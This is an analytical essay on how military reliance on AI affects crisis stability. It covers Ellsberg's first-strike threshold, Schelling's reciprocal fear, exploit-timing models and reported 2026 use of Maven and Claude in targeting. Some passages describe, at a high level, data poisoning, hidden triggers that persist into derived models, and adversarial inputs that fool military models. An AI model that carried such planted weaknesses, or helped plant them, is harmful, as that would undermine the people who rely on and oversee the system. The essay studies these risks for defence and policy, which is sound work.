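# Military AI and crisis stability: when vulnerable systems create pressure to strike early

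## What crisis stability means and when striking first pays

Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis would gain enough from attacking first to be tempted to do it. American strategists developed the idea in the late 1950s, when they began to worry that two nuclear-armed states could end up in a war neither wanted because each feared letting the other move first. Analysts have since applied the idea to conventional and cyber forces, and more recently to armed forces that rely on artificial intelligence (AI).

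AI can affect crisis stability by making military capabilities perishable. A force that depends on AI may fight very well until an opponent finds a way to deceive or disable the software. AI-assisted search may expose hidden missile launchers and submarines. An attack that a state has prepared against an opponent's AI may stop working before the state uses it. Whoever holds such a capability faces use-or-lose pressure, an incentive to use it now because waiting may leave it destroyed, disabled or useless. Scholars disagree about how much this adds to the danger of a crisis, in large part because they disagree about when striking first is advantageous.

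### Crisis, arms-race and strategic stability

Governments often use the phrase "strategic stability" without defining it. In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Acton (2013) reports three senses noticed by Edward Warner, an American arms-control official. In the narrowest sense, states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up their nuclear forces. A broader sense is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and the broadest is peace across a region or the world. Only the narrowest sense helps much in judging a weapon or a piece of software, because almost anything can affect world peace.

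Acton narrows the definition further by considering motive. He calls a crisis stable when fear of an imminent nuclear attack gives neither side a reason, real or imagined, to fire its own nuclear weapons first. If a state starts a war out of ambition, crisis instability did not cause it. Arms-race stability means that no state feels a need to enlarge or improve its nuclear force out of fear that an opponent would gain by striking first in a future crisis. Acton treats the two kinds of stability as one phenomenon on different timescales, which he calls strategic stability. A state that doubts whether its forces would survive an attack can fire them within minutes or hours, raise their alert level over hours or days, move existing weapons over months, or build new ones over years.

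No state has yet fired a nuclear weapon out of fear for its forces, though Acton notes that Soviet war plans in the 1960s rested entirely on striking before an American attack. States have, however, responded to that fear in slower ways that stop short of attack. In October 1969, at the height of a border crisis with the Soviet Union, the Chinese defence minister Lin Biao ordered a nuclear alert because he feared an imminent Soviet strike. In August 1978 the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases, and then dispersed planes from them, after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast. Nikita Khrushchev decided to send missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because he had learned that Washington had examined a first-strike plan the summer before. Such responses carry their own risks, since an opponent may read dispersal as preparation for war, and scattered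 forces are more prone to accidental or unauthorised launch.

Stephen Prowse and Albert Wohlstetter objected in 1988 that the concept of crisis stability treats a mistaken fear of attack as the main reason states attack, when wars mostly have political causes. Acton agrees about the causes but replies that defenders of the concept never denied this. Their claim is about what happens once relations have already broken down, for whatever reason. That seems a fair answer, and it also limits the worry about AI. Fragile software may matter a great deal when two states are already close to war, but it will not lead two contented states to fight.

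Much Cold War work measured an even narrower concept, first-strike stability. Analysts modelled the hardness of silos and the accuracy of missiles to find out which side would do better by striking first. Acton considers first-strike stability necessary for crisis stability but insufficient, because the models left out panic, bad advice and misperception. He also thinks a frightened state is more likely to use a few nuclear weapons to scare its opponent into backing down than to attempt a disarming strike, which hardly any state could carry out.

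### Second strikes, and two reasons for going first

The classic remedy for reciprocal fear is a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A counterforce strike threatens that capability by trying to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they can be used. By 1969, when the superpowers began negotiating limits on their nuclear forces, strategists had a standard for stability, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Contemplating Strategic Stability*. Each side should be able to suffer a large nuclear attack and still reply with overwhelming destruction. Missile submarines and mobile launchers help meet that standard because they are hard to find. Non-nuclear weapons now threaten nuclear forces too. Acton points to precise conventional missiles, which might destroy nuclear forces before launch, and to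 missile defences, which might then intercept the few missiles that survive.

A government that doubts its ability to retaliate after an attack can also change its procedures. It can adopt launch on warning, which means firing once it detects an incoming attack and before anything lands. Or it can adopt pre-delegation, which means authorizing lower commanders in advance to use weapons, in case an attack kills the leadership. Both procedures make a disarming attack less promising, but they also leave less chance to catch a mistake.

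Pre-emption is attacking because one believes the other side is about to attack. A preventive attack happens when a state expects the other side to be stronger later and prefers to fight now, even if it sees no sign of an attack on the way. Crisis stability mainly concerns pre-emption, but a government can have both motives at once, for example if it fears an attack next week and the loss of a capability next month.

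### The threshold for striking first

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, reduced the decision to a short calculation. Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, imagined each superpower choosing between "wait" and "strike". A state assigns the value P to continued peace, F to striking first and S to being struck first. Peace is best and being struck first is worst, so P > F > S. Let p be the state's estimate of the probability that the other side will attack if the state waits.

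Striking yields F. Waiting yields P if no attack comes and S if one does, which averages out at (1 − p)P + pS. Striking is the better choice when F is larger than that average, and rearranging gives the condition:

p > (P − F) / (P − S)

Ellsberg called the fraction on the right the "critical risk". When a state believes the probability of being attacked is above this level, it does better by attacking first, even if it would much rather have peace.

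Suppose a state values peace at 0, striking first at −60 and being struck first at −100. The first-strike advantage, the difference between striking first and being struck first, is 40. The threshold is 60/100, or 0.6, so the state attacks only if it thinks the probability of an enemy attack is above 60%.

Now suppose the state's forces depend on systems that an attacker can disable. Striking first is as good as before, because the systems still work at that moment. Being struck first is much worse, say −150, because the state would have to fight without them. The threshold drops to 60/150, or 0.4. The state now needs less evidence of danger before attacking looks less bad than waiting, even though it is no more aggressive and values peace as much as before.

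Secure retaliation, by contrast, raises the threshold. If the opponent is certain to hit back, striking first yields −90, compared with −100 for being struck. The threshold rises to 90/100, or 0.9, so only near-certainty of attack would justify striking first. If F fell to S, the threshold would reach 1 and striking first would gain nothing.

The value of peace can also change. Ellsberg mentions losses in a limited war as one thing that makes waiting less attractive. If P is −30, and F and S remain at −60 and −100 as in the first case, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 30/70, or about 0.43. A conventional war that is going badly could therefore bring nuclear use closer even when the nuclear forces are perfectly safe. If P fell below F, the state would prefer to attack even if p were zero, which would be a preventive attack.

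Ellsberg's example was a proposal to place American medium-range missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. A Soviet surprise attack could easily destroy them, so they would do little to deter one. They would also make an American first strike much more effective, leaving the Soviets worse off if the Americans went first, so both thresholds would fall. Submarines and hardened missiles had the opposite effect, because they could survive an attack without adding much to the power of a first strike. An AI-dependent force resembles the European missiles to the extent that it is powerful when it strikes first and easy to disable when it does not. Writers on military technology call this combination the capability/vulnerability paradox.

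Ellsberg was rightly modest about the formula. It treats a government as one person with settled values, and nobody can measure S precisely. He wanted a wide gap between the value of waiting and the value of striking because estimates may be wrong, circumstances may shift and subordinates may act without orders. He warned that if the threshold is low, even the ambiguous signals that any warning system occasionally produces could make an attack look rational.

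### How one side's fear raises the other's

So far p has simply been given. In a real crisis it depends on the opponent, who is doing the same sum.

Suppose two states, A and B, know each other's thresholds but can only guess how alarmed the other is. Each considers every level of alarm in the other, from 0 to 1, equally likely. B attacks if its alarm exceeds its threshold, so from A's point of view the chance of an attack is 1 minus B's threshold. If both thresholds are 0.6, each side sees a 0.4 chance of attack and waits. If B's forces then become easy to disable and its threshold drops to 0.4, A sees a 0.6 chance of attack, which equals its own threshold, even though A's forces haven't changed. If A's forces become just as fragile, each side sees a 0.6 chance of attack against a threshold of 0.4, and both have reason to strike. With thresholds of 0.9, each would see only a 0.1 chance.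 The assumption that every level of alarm is equally likely is artificial, and real governments have spies and hotlines to improve their guesses, but the pattern fits Ellsberg's remark that the two sides' fears interact most when both critical risks are low.

The economist Thomas Schelling examined whether such fears multiply. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) begins from the intuition that a small temptation to attack might grow through rounds of "he thinks we think he'll attack". The full analysis appears in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960), and its first result goes against this intuition. Schelling gave each player a known chance of attacking for no good reason, for instance through madness or accident. Joint peace was worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and simultaneous attack 0. If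 each player had a 0.2 chance of attacking for no good reason, both still did best by waiting, so fear of the other's fear added nothing to the danger. Once either player's chance passed 0.5, the other had good reason to attack, both knew it, and war became certain. Between calculating players who know the odds, the danger therefore either stays at its base level or jumps to certainty, without spiraling in between.

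The spiral returns when people stop behaving that way. Schelling imagines an armed householder and an armed burglar. Each is more likely to shoot when nervous, and watching the other makes him more nervous. A government that decides by something like a vote can show the same pattern, because more of its members favor attacking as the danger rises. For machines, the most important case is an imperfect warning system. With equipment of a given quality, a state can miss fewer real attacks only by accepting more false alarms. As it grows more afraid, it requires less evidence before responding, which makes a mistaken attack more likely. Its opponent sees this and requires less evidence too. The danger may settle at a higher level or keep rising, depending on how strongly each side reacts to the other. In either case, both can end up worse off than if they had agreed to require more evidence.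 Schelling adds that better equipment does not always help, since some improvements change the trade-off so that each side accepts more false alarms than before.

Vulnerable forces lower the threshold for striking first, but they do not automatically set off a spiral of fear. Much then depends on whether each side can judge the other's odds. Hidden flaws in AI software make those odds harder to judge.

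Governments do not always want to minimize the danger. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy, reports that during the 1961 Berlin crisis he advised President Kennedy that any use of nuclear weapons should aim to raise the risk facing Moscow, with the destruction of targets only incidental. Schelling had explained why reciprocal fear is dangerous, but he also saw bargaining value in it. A state that hopes to win a crisis by manipulating risk may tolerate considerable instability and may be slow to reassure its opponent.

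### What machine learning adds

Most of the AI discussed here is machine learning. Engineers give a program many examples, and a procedure called training adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. The resulting model sorts new images, signals or text using patterns it picked up during training. Because no one wrote those patterns down, as programmers do with the rules in older software, it is hard to predict where they will fail.

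An opponent can exploit that in two main ways. Adversarial inputs are designed to make the model give a wrong output. For example, markings on a tank could lead an image-recognition model to report it as a lorry. Data poisoning is tampering with the training data so that the finished model fails, either in general or when it receives a signal the attacker has chosen. Models also fail without enemy interference when conditions differ from their training data. Nuclear warning would be an extreme case. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that developers would have to train a model for detecting nuclear attack on simulated data, because there is no large set of real attacks to learn from.

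With this in hand one can separate the capabilities that a state might fear losing, which writing on AI and crises sometimes runs together.

A nuclear weapon that survives by hiding may become easier to find. Horowitz describes drones that follow mobile missile launchers while software combines their pictures with other intelligence, and sensors in narrow seas that detect passing submarines. The weapon still works, but its owner fears that an enemy will destroy it before it can fire, which lowers S. Firing is one response, but moving the launcher or sending more submarines to sea may protect the weapon without firing it.

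An opponent can leave a force that relies on AI far less able to function without damaging any vehicle or missile, by fooling the model that recognises targets or cutting off the network it runs on. This also lowers S, as in the second worked case above. Unlike with an exposed launcher, the owner may never notice the problem, because a good deception looks like normal operation.

An exploit is a prepared way of using a flaw in a system to attack it. The attacker loses it if the defender patches the software or retrains the model, even as routine maintenance. That leaves S unchanged but makes F worse. Suppose striking is worth −60 with the exploit and −90 once the defender has closed the flaw. The threshold is then 0.9, so the crisis is calmer after the exploit is lost. The pressure to strike comes before that, because a state that expects war anyway can fight it this week with its best opening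 move or next week without it. The one-step formula leaves out what the state would lose by waiting. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, a 2020 article on cyber conflict, cites work by Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan on why states hold such tools back. One reason is that using an exploit reveals a specific flaw, which the victim can then close. The article also argues that the temptation to use these tools early grows in an acute crisis, when war seems likely and surprise matters most.

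None of these losses creates pressure to attack by itself. The owner must also believe that the capability is exposed, expect an attack (or, in the case of the exploit, a war), and be able to save something by acting now that it would lose by waiting. A commander who doesn't know that an enemy has poisoned his targeting model feels no pressure from it, however bad his position. If he discovers the flaw outside a crisis, he will repair it. If he discovers it during a crisis but attacking would leave him no better off, because retaliation is certain or because the flaw would spoil his own attack too, then F is close to S and he gains nothing by striking early.

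A false belief that forces are vulnerable can create the same pressure to strike first as real vulnerability. Acton argues that fear of conventional missiles and missile defences could create pressure to pre-empt whether or not that fear is technically justified. A government that wrongly thinks its submarines can be detected will act on that belief.

### Where armed forces use it in late 2026

Armed forces now use machine learning at scale to find and rank targets. The clearest public case is the American war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The main tool was the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system built by the data company Palantir. Such systems sort information or recommend actions while a person decides. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that Maven helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours,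 and that the total reached 13,000 after one month.

Accounts of what the software did come largely from unnamed officials. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), which relays the Washington Post, describes Maven working with Anthropic's language model, Claude. Together they reportedly proposed hundreds of targets before the attack, gave coordinates, ranked the targets by importance and assessed the results of strikes afterwards. Ajker Patrika's *ইরানে মার্কিন হামলার কেন্দ্রীয় ভূমিকায় এআই, ব্যবহৃত হচ্ছে যেভাবে*, which relays the same reporting, states that Maven had more than 20,000 military users by the previous May. Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026) reports a senior Pentagon official's claim that the strikes also used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

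The military quickly came to depend on Anthropic's technology. Hours before the bombing began, President Trump ordered government agencies to stop using it within six months, after a dispute over domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The military kept using it in the meantime. One source quoted by A News said that if the company tried to cut off access, the administration could use its legal powers to keep the technology until a replacement was ready. A military that depends on a system this way would be harmed by losing it, although here the threat came from a supplier and not from an enemy.

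The war also suggests how leaders might misjudge F. O'Connor writes that the conflict was still unresolved nearly nine months after the opening strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told him that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. In the first worked example, a leader who believes that a fast opening makes striking first worth −40, when its true value is −60, acts on a threshold of 0.4 instead of the correct 0.6. The war otherwise provides little evidence about crisis stability, because the United States chose to begin it, against a state without nuclear weapons.

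AI has a much smaller known role in nuclear command and control, which consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures a state uses to warn of attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, found no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into these systems or its formal procedures for deciding on nuclear use. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that AI in American nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to its use in planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though some effort is going into the cybersecurity of nuclear communications. Secrecy limits what outsiders can know, and Horowitz calls the available evidence nascent at best.

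Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, worries more about AI influencing nuclear decisions indirectly. The US Air Force alone owns over 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many more conventional sensors and networks feed into them or could. He thinks AI will almost certainly enter those neighbouring systems. A president might then weigh a warning without knowing that a model had shaped it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, would make an error harder to catch. In the formula, that error would be a wrong value of p.

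## The view that fragile AI creates pressure to act early

Armed forces rely on software far more in conventional war than in nuclear command, and the argument that this reliance makes crises more dangerous also began with conventional forces. The argument predates most military use of machine learning. Schneider (2016) argued in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* that digital technology was making the American military both more effective and easier to cripple, and that this combination could push either side in a crisis to strike first.

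### Strong forces with a weak point

Schneider places armed forces on a spectrum of digital dependence. Digitally independent forces, such as those of Cuba or Zimbabwe, use weapons that don't connect to larger networks. They struggle to coordinate over long distances or to hit moving targets, but a hacker finds little in them worth attacking. Digitally enabled forces fight better with networks but can still fight without them. For example, their radar might receive targeting data from elsewhere but still find targets by itself if the link failed. In 2016 she put most states in this middle range, from Japan and South Korea to Iran and Brazil. Digitally dependent forces have given up older ways of fighting, so they lose much of their power without the network. Few if any states had gone that far, but she thought the United States, the United Kingdom and increasingly China were heading that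 way.

Her example of the trade-off is the radar that guides the SA-3, a Soviet-designed air-defence missile. The old analogue radar has a hard-to-read display, needs a well-trained crew and can take only a few instructions from headquarters. The digital version is easy to read, accepts targets from other sensors and counters some jamming automatically. The advertised chance of destroying a target rises from 0.5 to somewhere between 0.72 and 0.99. But the digital radar depends on software and network links that an enemy can attack. Reports suggest that Israel may have done this in 2007, shutting down upgraded Syrian air defences just before an air raid. Crews who train only on the automated system may also lose the ability to notice when someone is manipulating the picture and to override the system.

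American forces had similar weak points. The F-35 fighter relied on a networked logistics system to track the condition of each aircraft, while crews of other planes used paper logs. A team of US Navy testers broke into that system without anyone noticing. Schneider warns that such an attack could ground a whole fleet if no manual backup existed.

Dependence on vulnerable networks gives both sides a reason to move first. A weaker state facing a digitally dependent opponent expects to lose unless it cripples the opponent's networks at the outset. The stronger state knows this, and knows it can't fight well without those networks, so it has reason to destroy the weaker state's means of attack before they can be used. In Ellsberg's terms, the weaker side gains more from going first and the stronger side loses more from going second, which lowers the first-strike threshold for both. Even a state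 that would win easily with its systems working may therefore feel that it has to start the war.

On this view, the danger is greatest when a state's military is both highly capable and highly vulnerable. Schneider considers moderate capability with low vulnerability the most stable combination. She thought high capability with low vulnerability was impossible with the technology of 2016, because attackers had the advantage in cyberspace. Scholars of cyber conflict still disagree about how large that advantage is. If defenders could protect their networks at a reasonable cost, a state could be highly capable without being highly vulnerable.

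She cites oil as a precedent. Combustion engines strengthened armies, navies and air forces but made them dependent on fuel. An American oil embargo threatened to immobilize Japan's navy, and this weighed heavily in the Japanese decision to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941. The comparison fits a government that sees its strength running out better than it fits a crisis of mutual fear. Japan expected to be weaker later and was not reacting to an imminent American strike, so the attack was preventive, although Schneider calls it pre-emptive. Japan could also hope to end its shortage by seizing the oilfields of Southeast Asia, whereas a state can't fix a flawed targeting model by conquest.

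### How AI deepens the dependence

The weak points Schneider describes are mostly in networks, and an air force could protect some radars by disconnecting them. Disconnecting a machine learning system helps less, because a model on an isolated vehicle still needs data from its sensors, and the enemy controls part of what those sensors detect.

AI also takes over more of the work. The digital SA-3 radar still showed a picture to a crew, who could in principle doubt it. A model that recognizes targets itself replaces the judgment the crew would have used to check the picture. If analysts stop looking at raw images because software sorts thousands of them an hour, they will be out of practice when the software fails.

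The risk is greater when many systems are built from the same model. Hoffman (2021), in *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, describes how developers often take an existing model and train it further for a new task. A hidden weakness planted in the original can persist in every system built from it, so an attacker who compromises one supplier may reach many targets. Human crews make different mistakes at different times, but a hundred missile batteries running the same model could all make the same mistake at once, which is what an attacker planning an opening strike would want.

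### Spying that looks like preparation for attack

Hoffman wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. His main subject is the use of machine learning to defend computer networks, a narrower topic than military AI in general. A defensive model learns what malicious files or normal traffic look like and flags anything suspicious. More ambitious versions, mostly academic projects when he wrote, would rearrange a network during an attack and lure the intruder into decoys. Hoffman assumes that such defences will one day work at scale and that the known weaknesses of machine learning will persist. He then asks how rival states would behave.

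Attackers can fool a model reliably much more easily if they know its design and training data. Without that knowledge, they can build a substitute, find an input that fools it and hope that the same input fools the real model, which is more likely the more closely the two resemble each other. Probing the real system would teach them more but might alert the defender. Researchers who got past a commercial antivirus product in 2019 had public information about how it worked, but a spy agency would not have such information about a closed military network. The agency's best option may be to break into the place where developers train the model, long before any war, and either steal a copy or plant a weakness.

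The defender has a similar problem. A programmer can often patch ordinary software by rewriting the faulty lines, but a model needs retraining, and training it to resist one deception may leave it open to another. The machine-learning researchers Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot compared this to whack-a-mole. Since nobody can prepare a model for every attack, a defender benefits from knowing which attack a particular rival has ready. The most direct way to find out is to break into the rival's networks, or into a third country's networks where the rival is operating.

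Both sides therefore want to get inside each other's systems early, and the victim of an intrusion can't easily tell what it is for. Suppose State A discovers during a crisis that someone copied the model guarding its air-defence network six weeks ago. State B may have taken it only to improve a defensive model of its own, but A would see the same evidence if B were about to blind its radars. Hoffman cites Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), who argue that a state may escalate because it misreads an intrusion in this way. Hoffman argues that machine learning makes this mistake more likely, because A may have no quick way to check whether the intruder has found a fatal flaw. If A can't rule out an attack on its radars, it may act as though one were coming.

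He adds two situations that could produce use-or-lose pressure. A state that has tailored an attack to the exact configuration of an enemy's model may prefer to use it soon, because the attack may stop working once the model changes. And a state that suddenly finds a critical flaw in its own defences, with no easy remedy, may consider pre-empting the attack it expects.

Hoffman describes his study as speculative. He deliberately chose a possible worst case and does not estimate how likely it is. He also describes two ways things could turn out better. First, machine-learning security might mature as cryptography did after the 1990s, when attackers routinely broke new schemes soon after publication. Defenders could then trust their models without knowing a rival's attacks in advance, so they would have less reason to intrude early. But attackers would have even more reason to sabotage a model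 during development, since they could no longer count on finding a flaw in the finished product. Second, research might reach a dead end and models might stay easy to fool. Attackers would then have no greater need for early access than they do today, but defenders would have stronger reasons to spy on them.

The argument applies only partly to battlefield systems. Hoffman notes that hackers can probe a network defence repeatedly, whereas an army gets only occasional chances to test an enemy's autonomous weapon in combat. A state that has rarely seen its rival's targeting model at work would have more reason to steal it, and would also go to war less sure that its trick would work.

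### Why a calm record may mislead

Jason Healey and Robert Jervis accept in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* that states have so far mostly answered cyberattacks with restraint, but they doubt that this will hold in a severe crisis. They argue that in quieter periods, cyber operations relieve pressure by letting leaders respond without killing anyone. In June 2019, for instance, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes and allowed a cyber operation against Iranian computers instead. Iran did not respond with violence.

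Cyber tools used to relieve tension, but Healey and Jervis describe several ways in which this could change. As economies come to depend on networks for their survival, a cyberattack could set off a crisis. Crises with other causes may also become more frequent, and states facing them may attempt bolder cyber operations than they would in calmer years. Healey and Jervis use the term "escalation inversion" for the temptation to use cyber tools early when war seems near, because the tools then speed up escalation to war.

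Proponents of this view don't think it matters much whether a surprise cyberattack would really be decisive, as long as policymakers believe it might be. That makes their warning hard to refute with technical evidence. It also means that the danger could shrink if leaders became more sceptical that such an attack would be decisive, even if no one fixed the flaws in the AI systems.

Pearl Harbor also illustrates the pressure to use a weapon before losing the advantage of surprise. Healey and Jervis imagine a state that has secretly developed torpedoes that work in shallow harbours. Once the enemy learns of them, it can protect its ships. If war looks inevitable, the state therefore has a good reason to use the torpedoes before the enemy finds out.

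### When to use an attack that will expire

The strength of that reason depends on how soon the secret is likely to become useless. Axelrod and Iliev (2014) built a simple model of the choice between using an exploit now and waiting in *Timing of cyber conflict*. In each period, a year in their examples, the holder of an exploit sees the current stakes, meaning how much it would gain by using the exploit now. It doesn't know what the stakes will be later, but it knows how often high and low stakes occur.

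Persistence, R, is the chance that an unused exploit will still work next period, and stealth, H, is the chance that it will still work next period after being used. (Axelrod and Iliev call these P and S, but Ellsberg's formula already uses those letters.) Let w be the discount applied to next period's gains and V the value of holding a working exploit.

Using the exploit at stakes s yields s + wHV, which is the gain now plus the chance of using it again. Waiting yields wRV. Using it is better when:

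s > wV(R − H)

The right-hand side is the future value the holder gives up by using the exploit now. Axelrod and Iliev look for the best threshold by comparing the values that different thresholds produce, but this rule follows directly from their equation.

A numerical answer also requires V, which depends on the threshold. Suppose the threshold is T and the stakes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The holder can always get wRV by waiting, and when the stakes exceed T, it also gets the excess. The excess averages (1 − T)²/2, counting periods below the threshold as zero. So V = wRV + (1 − T)²/2, and T = wV(R − H).

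With w = 0.95 and H = 0.2, if the exploit has a 0.9 chance of surviving unused, V is about 0.79 and the threshold is about 0.52, and the holder would use the exploit in about 48% of periods. If that chance is only 0.5, V falls to about 0.64 and the threshold to about 0.18, and the holder would use it in about 82% of periods.

Persistence therefore gives states a reason to wait, while stealth gives them a reason to act sooner, because a stealthy exploit will probably work again after it is used. Waiting also makes sense when the stakes are rarely high but sometimes very high. States usually gain far more from a cyberattack in a major war than in an ordinary year, so Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging one's own vulnerability by what rivals do when little is at stake, since those rivals may be saving their best tools.

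Axelrod and Iliev apply their model to one resource that might not have lasted and one that probably would have. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, relied on four undisclosed software flaws, so it could easily have stopped working before anyone used it. It was also well hidden and escaped detection for 17 months. The model predicts early use in such a case, and Stuxnet was apparently used early. The second case is China's decision in 2010 to stop exporting rare-earth minerals to Japan after Japan detained a fishing captain. China controlled 97% of world exports and could probably have kept that leverage for years, but after the cutoff importers began to develop other sources. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China acted too early. The cases illustrate the model more than they test it, because Axelrod and Iliev already knew the outcomes when they estimated persistence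 and stealth.

#### What changes in a crisis

The model gives less support than it first seems to for the idea that fragile AI creates pressure to act early in a crisis. An exploit with a 0.5 chance of lasting a year has about a 0.97 chance of lasting two weeks, if the risk is spread evenly over the year. The owner therefore has little to fear from an ordinary two-week delay. An approaching war makes waiting more attractive, because the stakes are about to rise.

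The pressure to strike early appears when the crisis shortens the time an exploit will keep working. A worried defender may hunt for intruders, retrain its models or take systems off the network. Healey and Jervis quote a report co-written by Jim Miller, a former senior Pentagon official, which warns that each side may fear that the other is about to reduce its vulnerability, and so attack while it still can.

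Suppose war is certain to start next week and an attacker has an exploit that will work only once. Using it today would be worth 80% of what it would be worth next week. If the exploit has a 97% chance of still working next week, the attacker does better to wait. If the defender orders its models retrained and that chance falls to 50%, the attacker does better to strike today. The defender's precaution would then prompt the early attack, provided that the attacker found out about it. If waiting might avoid the war, however, the attacker also has to weigh the harm of starting it, which will usually be far greater than the value of any exploit.

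The model does little to explain a contest between two frightened states. It assumes that today's stakes are unrelated to tomorrow's, but Axelrod and Iliev concede that a link would make sense over very short intervals, and a crisis is such an interval. They also leave for later research the case in which each side can attack the other, so the model omits Schelling's reciprocal fear.

Paulson and Griffin are harsher in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*. They find the idea of stakes too vague to use, because politicians in polarized politics tend to think every situation is high-stakes. They also object that the model has no term for losses after discovery, such as the diplomatic damage when Germany found out about alleged American spying on Chancellor Merkel's phone. As a result, they say, the model may encourage states to use cyberweapons "early and often".

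Paulson and Griffin's own model subtracts such losses. When gains and losses are constant or shrink over time, a state should use a weapon immediately or never. In a crisis, this means a state should let an expiring exploit expire if the losses from discovery or retaliation would outweigh the gains. They also simulated gains that rise and fall at random over ten steps, and found that larger swings moved the best moment to attack from the end of the period to near the beginning. This is weak evidence for acting early in a volatile crisis, because they picked the best moment in each run after seeing how it turned out, which a government cannot do.

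### Whether striking first would help

A more basic problem with the whole argument is that attacking doesn't repair a flawed model, and the flaw may spoil the owner's attack too. The owner gains by going first only if this stops the enemy from exploiting the flaw. A first strike might do so if the enemy needs jammers, anti-satellite weapons or missiles aimed at data centres, since the owner can bomb those. Malicious code is harder to destroy because the enemy can keep copies anywhere, and hitting a cyber unit's headquarters may not stop a program already inside the network. Schneider's case for a first strike by the stronger side is therefore more convincing when the threat to its networks is physical.

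A defender of the argument could answer that deception takes time. Troops have to put misleading markings on their tanks, and someone has to send the signal that triggers a hidden weakness. In a surprise attack, an AI-dependent force might fight well for several days before the enemy managed either. That could be enough in a short war over a small island, but in a long war the enemy would have time to exploit the flaw.

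In Hoffman's argument, an owner can feel pressure to act early without knowing of a specific flaw, just from knowing that such models are often fragile and that an intruder has been near this one. Rivals can also create doubt deliberately, by feeding a model inputs that cause false alarms until its users stop trusting it. Hoffman mentions a 2015 accusation that Kaspersky, a cybersecurity company, had planted fake samples in a shared malware database so that competitors' products would flag harmless files. General doubt about a model seems unlikely to start a war by itself, since a government will have lived with it for years. The discovery of an intrusion at the height of a crisis is more dangerous because it is new and needs an explanation.

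Even a government that has good reason to distrust its software can switch the model off and go back to human operators and older equipment instead of attacking. The force will be slower and will probably miss targets, but that is usually a far smaller loss than war. Schneider herself recommends preparing for this with manual modes, practice at operating off the network, and campaign plans that can survive the loss of digital systems. She admits that this is expensive and that practicing the old procedures takes time away from mastering the new ones. As an example of the benefit, she notes that the computers in American nuclear command still used floppy disks in 2016, which made them harder to hack.

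A manual fallback only helps if it exists before the crisis. Crews can't relearn manual skills in a week, and a military under pressure to save money will tend to let those skills lapse. The fallback is also much less attractive to a state that is sure war is coming and expects the enemy's AI to work. Because that state no longer sees peace as an option, it compares manual operation with fighting at full strength today.

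Cyberattacks may be too slow to drive a crisis. Borghard and Lonergan argue in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* that a state may not have the right cyberattack ready when it wants to retaliate, and can't be sure what the attack would do. Hoffman accepts that this could calm a crisis in some circumstances. If attacking an unfamiliar model takes months, a government that wants to retaliate immediately will have to wait or respond another way, which leaves time for diplomacy.

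However, the delay only restrains states that have not prepared, since a state that broke into its rival's networks last year has its attack ready. Slow preparation may even encourage states to break in during peacetime, leaving more intrusions for someone to discover at a bad moment. Healey and Jervis add that states in a severe crisis would use stockpiled tools and accept uncertainty that would normally deter them.

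A weaker state also has to consider what would follow a first strike. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy whom Healey and Jervis cite, asks how a first strike in cyberspace would produce a lasting political gain. It captures no territory, and the victim can respond with conventional weapons while it repairs its systems. The weaker state would have to achieve something durable before the stronger one recovered, such as seizing land that would be hard to retake. Without a plan to do so, the main result of disabling the networks would be a war with an angry and more powerful opponent.

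Neither side has much direct evidence. The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organization, points out that claims about cyber operations calming military crises are extrapolations from studies that were not designed to test that effect. On the pessimists' side, Schneider's main historical case concerns oil, and Hoffman offers a forecast.

The stronger state therefore has reason to strike early only if it expects the weaker one to attack its networks. If the weaker state doubts that its attack would work, or fears the consequences, it will probably hold back, and a stronger state that understood this could wait. But the weaker state has a strong reason to hide such doubts, because revealing them would make its threat less credible.

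## The view that AI search exposes nuclear forces, and the evidence on finding them

A state can face use-or-lose pressure even if its nuclear force uses no AI, because an opponent may use AI to find that force. If machine learning could reliably locate mobile launchers and submarines using data from satellites, drones and underwater microphones, a state that had felt safe for decades might enter a crisis unable to trust its deterrent.

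### The case that hiding is getting harder

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) is probably the best-known version of this argument. States have protected nuclear weapons by hardening them (in silos and bunkers), by concealing them, and by having many of them. Accurate missiles have made hardening less effective. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of the article, puts the chance that one American submarine-launched warhead would destroy a hardened silo at about 9% in 1985 and about 90% by 2017. Arsenals have also shrunk since the Cold War. Concealment is the remaining protection, and Lieber and Press think better sensors are eroding it too.

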